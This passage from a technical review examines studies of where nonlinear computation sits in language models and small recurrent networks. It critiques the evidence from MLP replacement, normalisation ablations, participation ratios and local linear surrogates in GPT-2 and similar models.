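Part of this effect could come from measuring it by the reciprocal of the answer's rank. Moving an answer from tenth place to fifth adds 0.1, while moving it from tenth to first adds 0.9, so two equal improvements in the model's raw score can look like an interaction. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw scores, which makes this explanation less likely.

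A linear classifier also identified the task from the vectors with over 98% accuracy. A representation can therefore be linear while the model uses it nonlinearly, and neither property shows up in the order of a single sublayer.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed the strongest attention links from the end of the instruction to the answer to see how the models use the vectors. Different tasks mostly used the same attention heads in early layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that an instruction vector selects which later heads take part. The evidence is correlational and comes from models with one billion parameters, but if they are right, an important nonlinear selection happens in the attention weights, where surrogates for MLPs can't reveal it.

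### Normalisation and activation functions can trade places

Normalisation is another source of nonlinearity outside the MLP. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on a 34-million-parameter Llama-style model. Changing or removing the activation function left perplexity close to its original level, because the gate's multiplication and the normalisation remained. Removing the normalisation or the residual connections made training fail.

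The failure is weak evidence that normalisation performs the model's nonlinear computation. Removing the residual connection, which is linear, had the same effect, so the cause may be unstable training. Other models can be trained without normalisation. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on computer code without it. Perplexity was higher than in the normalised models, rising from 2.71 to 3.22 with GELU activations and from 2.77 to 2.99 with ReLU.

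Jha and Reagen also looked at what the MLPs in these models were doing. They computed the covariance matrix of the hidden values before and after the activation function and compared the eigenvalues λ_i. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

which estimates how many directions share the variance. In ordinary GPT-2 models the activation function raises this number, spreading variance into directions that had held little of it. In the ReLU model without normalisation, the first two MLPs raised it by a factor of roughly 20 to 300. In the GELU version, the early MLPs hardly changed it. Removing one nonlinear operation thus gave some activation functions a larger job, and which MLPs took it on depended on the type of curve.

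The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, also matters. In GPT-2 models with 350 million parameters, the standard optimiser AdamW produced large increases in the participation ratio in the early layers, while the newer Muon produced small increases throughout. Jha and Reagen attribute this to AdamW letting the variance before the activation function collapse into a few directions, which the activation function then partly reverses. This adds to Whipp's case that a sublayer's linearity is learned, and has the advantage of comparing models with the same architecture.

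However, changes in these spectra show how much the activation function redistributes variance, not how nonlinear an MLP is. If all hidden values are independent and standard normal before a ReLU, they are still independent and have equal variances afterwards, so the participation ratio does not change. Yet the best linear fit to the ReLU misses 27% of each neuron's output variance. An order fitted to the same MLPs could therefore rank the layers differently than the changes in their spectra do.

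### Used and needed

A sublayer can be nonlinear even if the model's performance doesn't depend on that nonlinearity. Replacing one MLP at a time partly tests this dependence, and most single replacements in GPT-2 Medium degrade performance only slightly. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh then replaced several MLPs at once, which tests the localisation inference much better.

If each MLP's nonlinearity contributed independently, the degradation from replacing several MLPs together would roughly match the compounded degradation from replacing each one alone. For layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh reports a degradation of 1.6 to 2.5% for single replacements. The next table compounds these figures and compares them with the measured degradation from replacing the MLPs together, before any fine-tuning.

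| MLPs replaced together | Rise in perplexity expected from single costs | Rise measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (layers 10–13) | 7–10% | 18% |
| 12 (layers 4–15) | 21–34% | 246% |

The evaluation texts differed somewhat between experiments, but that can't explain the large gap in the second row. Although each of the twelve MLPs looks almost linear when tested alone, they are far from dispensable as a group.

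Two explanations are plausible. The MLPs may compensate for one another, so that the model can lose any one of them but not all. Or each linear map may change the inputs to the next, which was fitted on the original model's activations, as in Salfati's chain of replaced layers. Refitting every map on the altered model's activations would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would remove much of the input mismatch but would not restore the lost backup.

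Balogh also replaced the MLPs gradually, from the middle of the model outwards. Balogh kept the linear maps fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text for 50 steps after each replacement, then for another 200 steps at the end.

| MLPs replaced | Last layer added | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27.17 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 11 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
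| 5 | 14 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Replacing five MLPs with linear maps seems to hurt the model fairly little, but Balogh's experiment doesn't support the conclusion that it does no harm at all. Balogh compares the fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning, and Whipp's control experiment showed how much a brief fine-tuning on Wikipedia can lower GPT-2's perplexity by itself. The model with five linear maps is 10% worse than the fine-tuned model with only two.

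Balogh also concludes that layers further from the middle do more of the nonlinear computation. The experiment can't show this, because those layers were always replaced last, after many other MLPs were already gone. Replacing layer 8 alone gives the smallest penalty of any layer, 1.6%. Replacing it eighth added 6.4%, even after fine-tuning. The penalty depended on which other MLPs had been replaced, so it can't be a fixed property of the layer.

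### Longer fine-tuning and the missing LAMBADA control

In the longer experiment described earlier, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with linear maps and fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia. Balogh then added gates that mix each linear map with the original MLP and trained only the gates for 3,000 more steps. Only the gated version beat plain fine-tuning.

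The gated model reached a perplexity of 19.00, 17.3% below the original and about 0.6 points better than plain fine-tuning. This lead may be real, but it comes from one model, and the gated version has an advantage because it contains both the MLPs and the linear maps.

The gates also provide evidence against Balogh's view that the nonlinear MLPs were harmful in these layers. Continued training with the linear maps alone reached 13.5%, and restoring the original MLPs, with an average weight of 36%, raised this to 17.3%. If the MLPs' nonlinear output had been harmful, training should have pushed that weight towards zero.

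Results on LAMBADA, the fiction test, were much worse. Perplexity was 38.6% above the original after the 2,000 steps and 19.7% above it with the gates. Balogh's table shows that it had already risen by 36.7% immediately after the replacement, before any fine-tuning. This was about twice the 17.9% rise on Wikipedia, where the linear maps were fitted. The early rise contradicts Balogh's explanation, which attributes the LAMBADA results to fine-tuning on Wikipedia and not to the linear maps.

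Fine-tuning could still account for some of the final loss on LAMBADA. Balogh doesn't report a score for the plain fine-tuned model, which would show how much. So far, the claim that the model can do without these nonlinearities is supported only on the kind of text used to remove them.

### Networks with a known number of nonlinear units

Brenner and Koppe avoid much of this difficulty by building networks in which they control where the nonlinearity is. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025), they train small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state vector z forward:

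z_t = A·z_{t−1} + W·Φ(z_{t−1}) + C·s_t + h

Here s_t is the input, and Φ applies a ReLU to the last P entries of the state and leaves the others unchanged. With P = 0, the state evolves linearly. Raising P one unit at a time shows how much nonlinearity a task needs.

The tasks often needed very little nonlinearity. Nonlinear units made no significant difference in judging whether film reviews were positive. A linear network can't add two marked numbers in a long stream, but one nonlinear unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. When the right response depended on an earlier cue, linear networks performed at chance, and adding a single nonlinear unit made them almost perfect. When one network had to learn 11 tasks, the linear version solved only two.

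The single unit usually worked as a switch between two linear modes. A linear map can miss such a switch and still explain almost all of the variance. For example, if 99 of 100 independent state entries with equal variance and mean zero pass through unchanged and one goes through a ReLU, a linear map explains 99.9% of the variance of the result. If that one entry determines which rule to follow, the entire decision is in the 0.1% that the linear map misses.

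Fully nonlinear networks showed the opposite mismatch. The average activity of some units had shifted so far from zero that the ReLU was effectively a straight line. A fitted order would correctly show that these units behave linearly despite their nonlinear formula.

The most relevant result for localisation comes from SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions. One network encodes the command and another decodes it, with 128 units each. A completely linear encoder reached 99% accuracy with a decoder that had 64 nonlinear units, and a completely nonlinear encoder reached over 99% with a decoder that had only four nonlinear units. Most of the nonlinearity can therefore be in either the encoder or the decoder for this task, although accuracy never reached 80% with a completely linear decoder.

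These are small recurrent networks, and nobody has shown that transformers have the same freedom. But the result is a reason not to assume that a task requires nonlinearity where one trained model has it.

### Linear models of a single context

A model can also look linear because the test covers only small changes around one input. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) treats depth as time and the vector of the prompt's last token as the system's state. Its surrogate predicts what happens at the end of the model when someone adds a small vector to this state at a given layer.

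They build it as follows:

1. For a concept such as toxicity, find the direction at each layer that separates the average toxic prompt from the average harmless one.
2. Run a prompt through the model and calculate how each layer responds to small changes in the last token's vector, with the other tokens fixed.
3. Keep 32 directions per layer. One is the concept direction, and the others are chosen to cover the changes that a push along it causes in later layers.
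4. Multiply the reduced slope matrices from one layer to the next to predict how a push at any layer would change the concept score at the end.

They then made the same pushes in the real model, on different prompts, and compared the two profiles over depth. Across ten classification tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for GPT-2 small, 0.81 for Medium and 0.995 for Large. For steering, spreading a push across layers according to the surrogate's predictions often needed two to five times less energy (the sum of squared push sizes) than pushing equally at every layer.

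This is a strong result about dimension, since 32 directions are only 2.5% of GPT-2 Large's 1,280, but it is much weaker evidence of linearity. By the chain rule, the full slope matrices would exactly predict the effect of a small enough push on the same prompt, however nonlinear the model was. Keeping the other tokens fixed adds no error, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 can't receive information from the last one. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether 32 directions are enough and whether the average profile carries over to new prompts.

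The trend with size is based on three models from one family, and almost all of the improvement occurs between Medium and Large. Correlation also does not depend on overall scale, so a surrogate that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still score 1.

Nettasinghe and Joseph calculate new slope matrices for every prompt, so the nonlinearity is in how these matrices change between prompts, as with Golden's exact linear maps. They call their surrogate "deliberately local" and say it is not a global law of transformer computation.

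### Which readings survive

A fitted order validly describes one sublayer's function on the inputs used if the researcher leaves out the residual connection, but the order can change with other inputs. Researchers can't use it to rank sublayers by how much they contribute to the model's nonlinear computation.

A fitted order most reliably shows where nonlinear computation isn't needed. If replacing a sublayer with a linear map leaves the model's predictions unchanged without retraining, that sublayer's nonlinearity isn't needed on that text while the rest of the model is intact. To show the same for a group of sublayers, the researcher has to replace the whole group together. A high order is weaker evidence that a sublayer's nonlinearity is needed, because later sublayers may cancel the nonlinear part of its output or be unaffected by it.

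Locating a particular computation takes a joint experiment. The researcher would choose a task, replace sublayers A and B separately and together, refit the maps on the altered model's activations, and measure the rise in loss, L, each time. The interaction is

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

A clearly positive value means that the two sublayers depend on each other or back each other up, which testing each one alone can't reveal. Testing all pairs of the 24 sublayers in GPT-2 small takes 276 joint replacements, which is manageable for a model of that size. The surrogates for attention sublayers need to keep access to earlier tokens. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the loss of memory along with the loss of nonlinearity.
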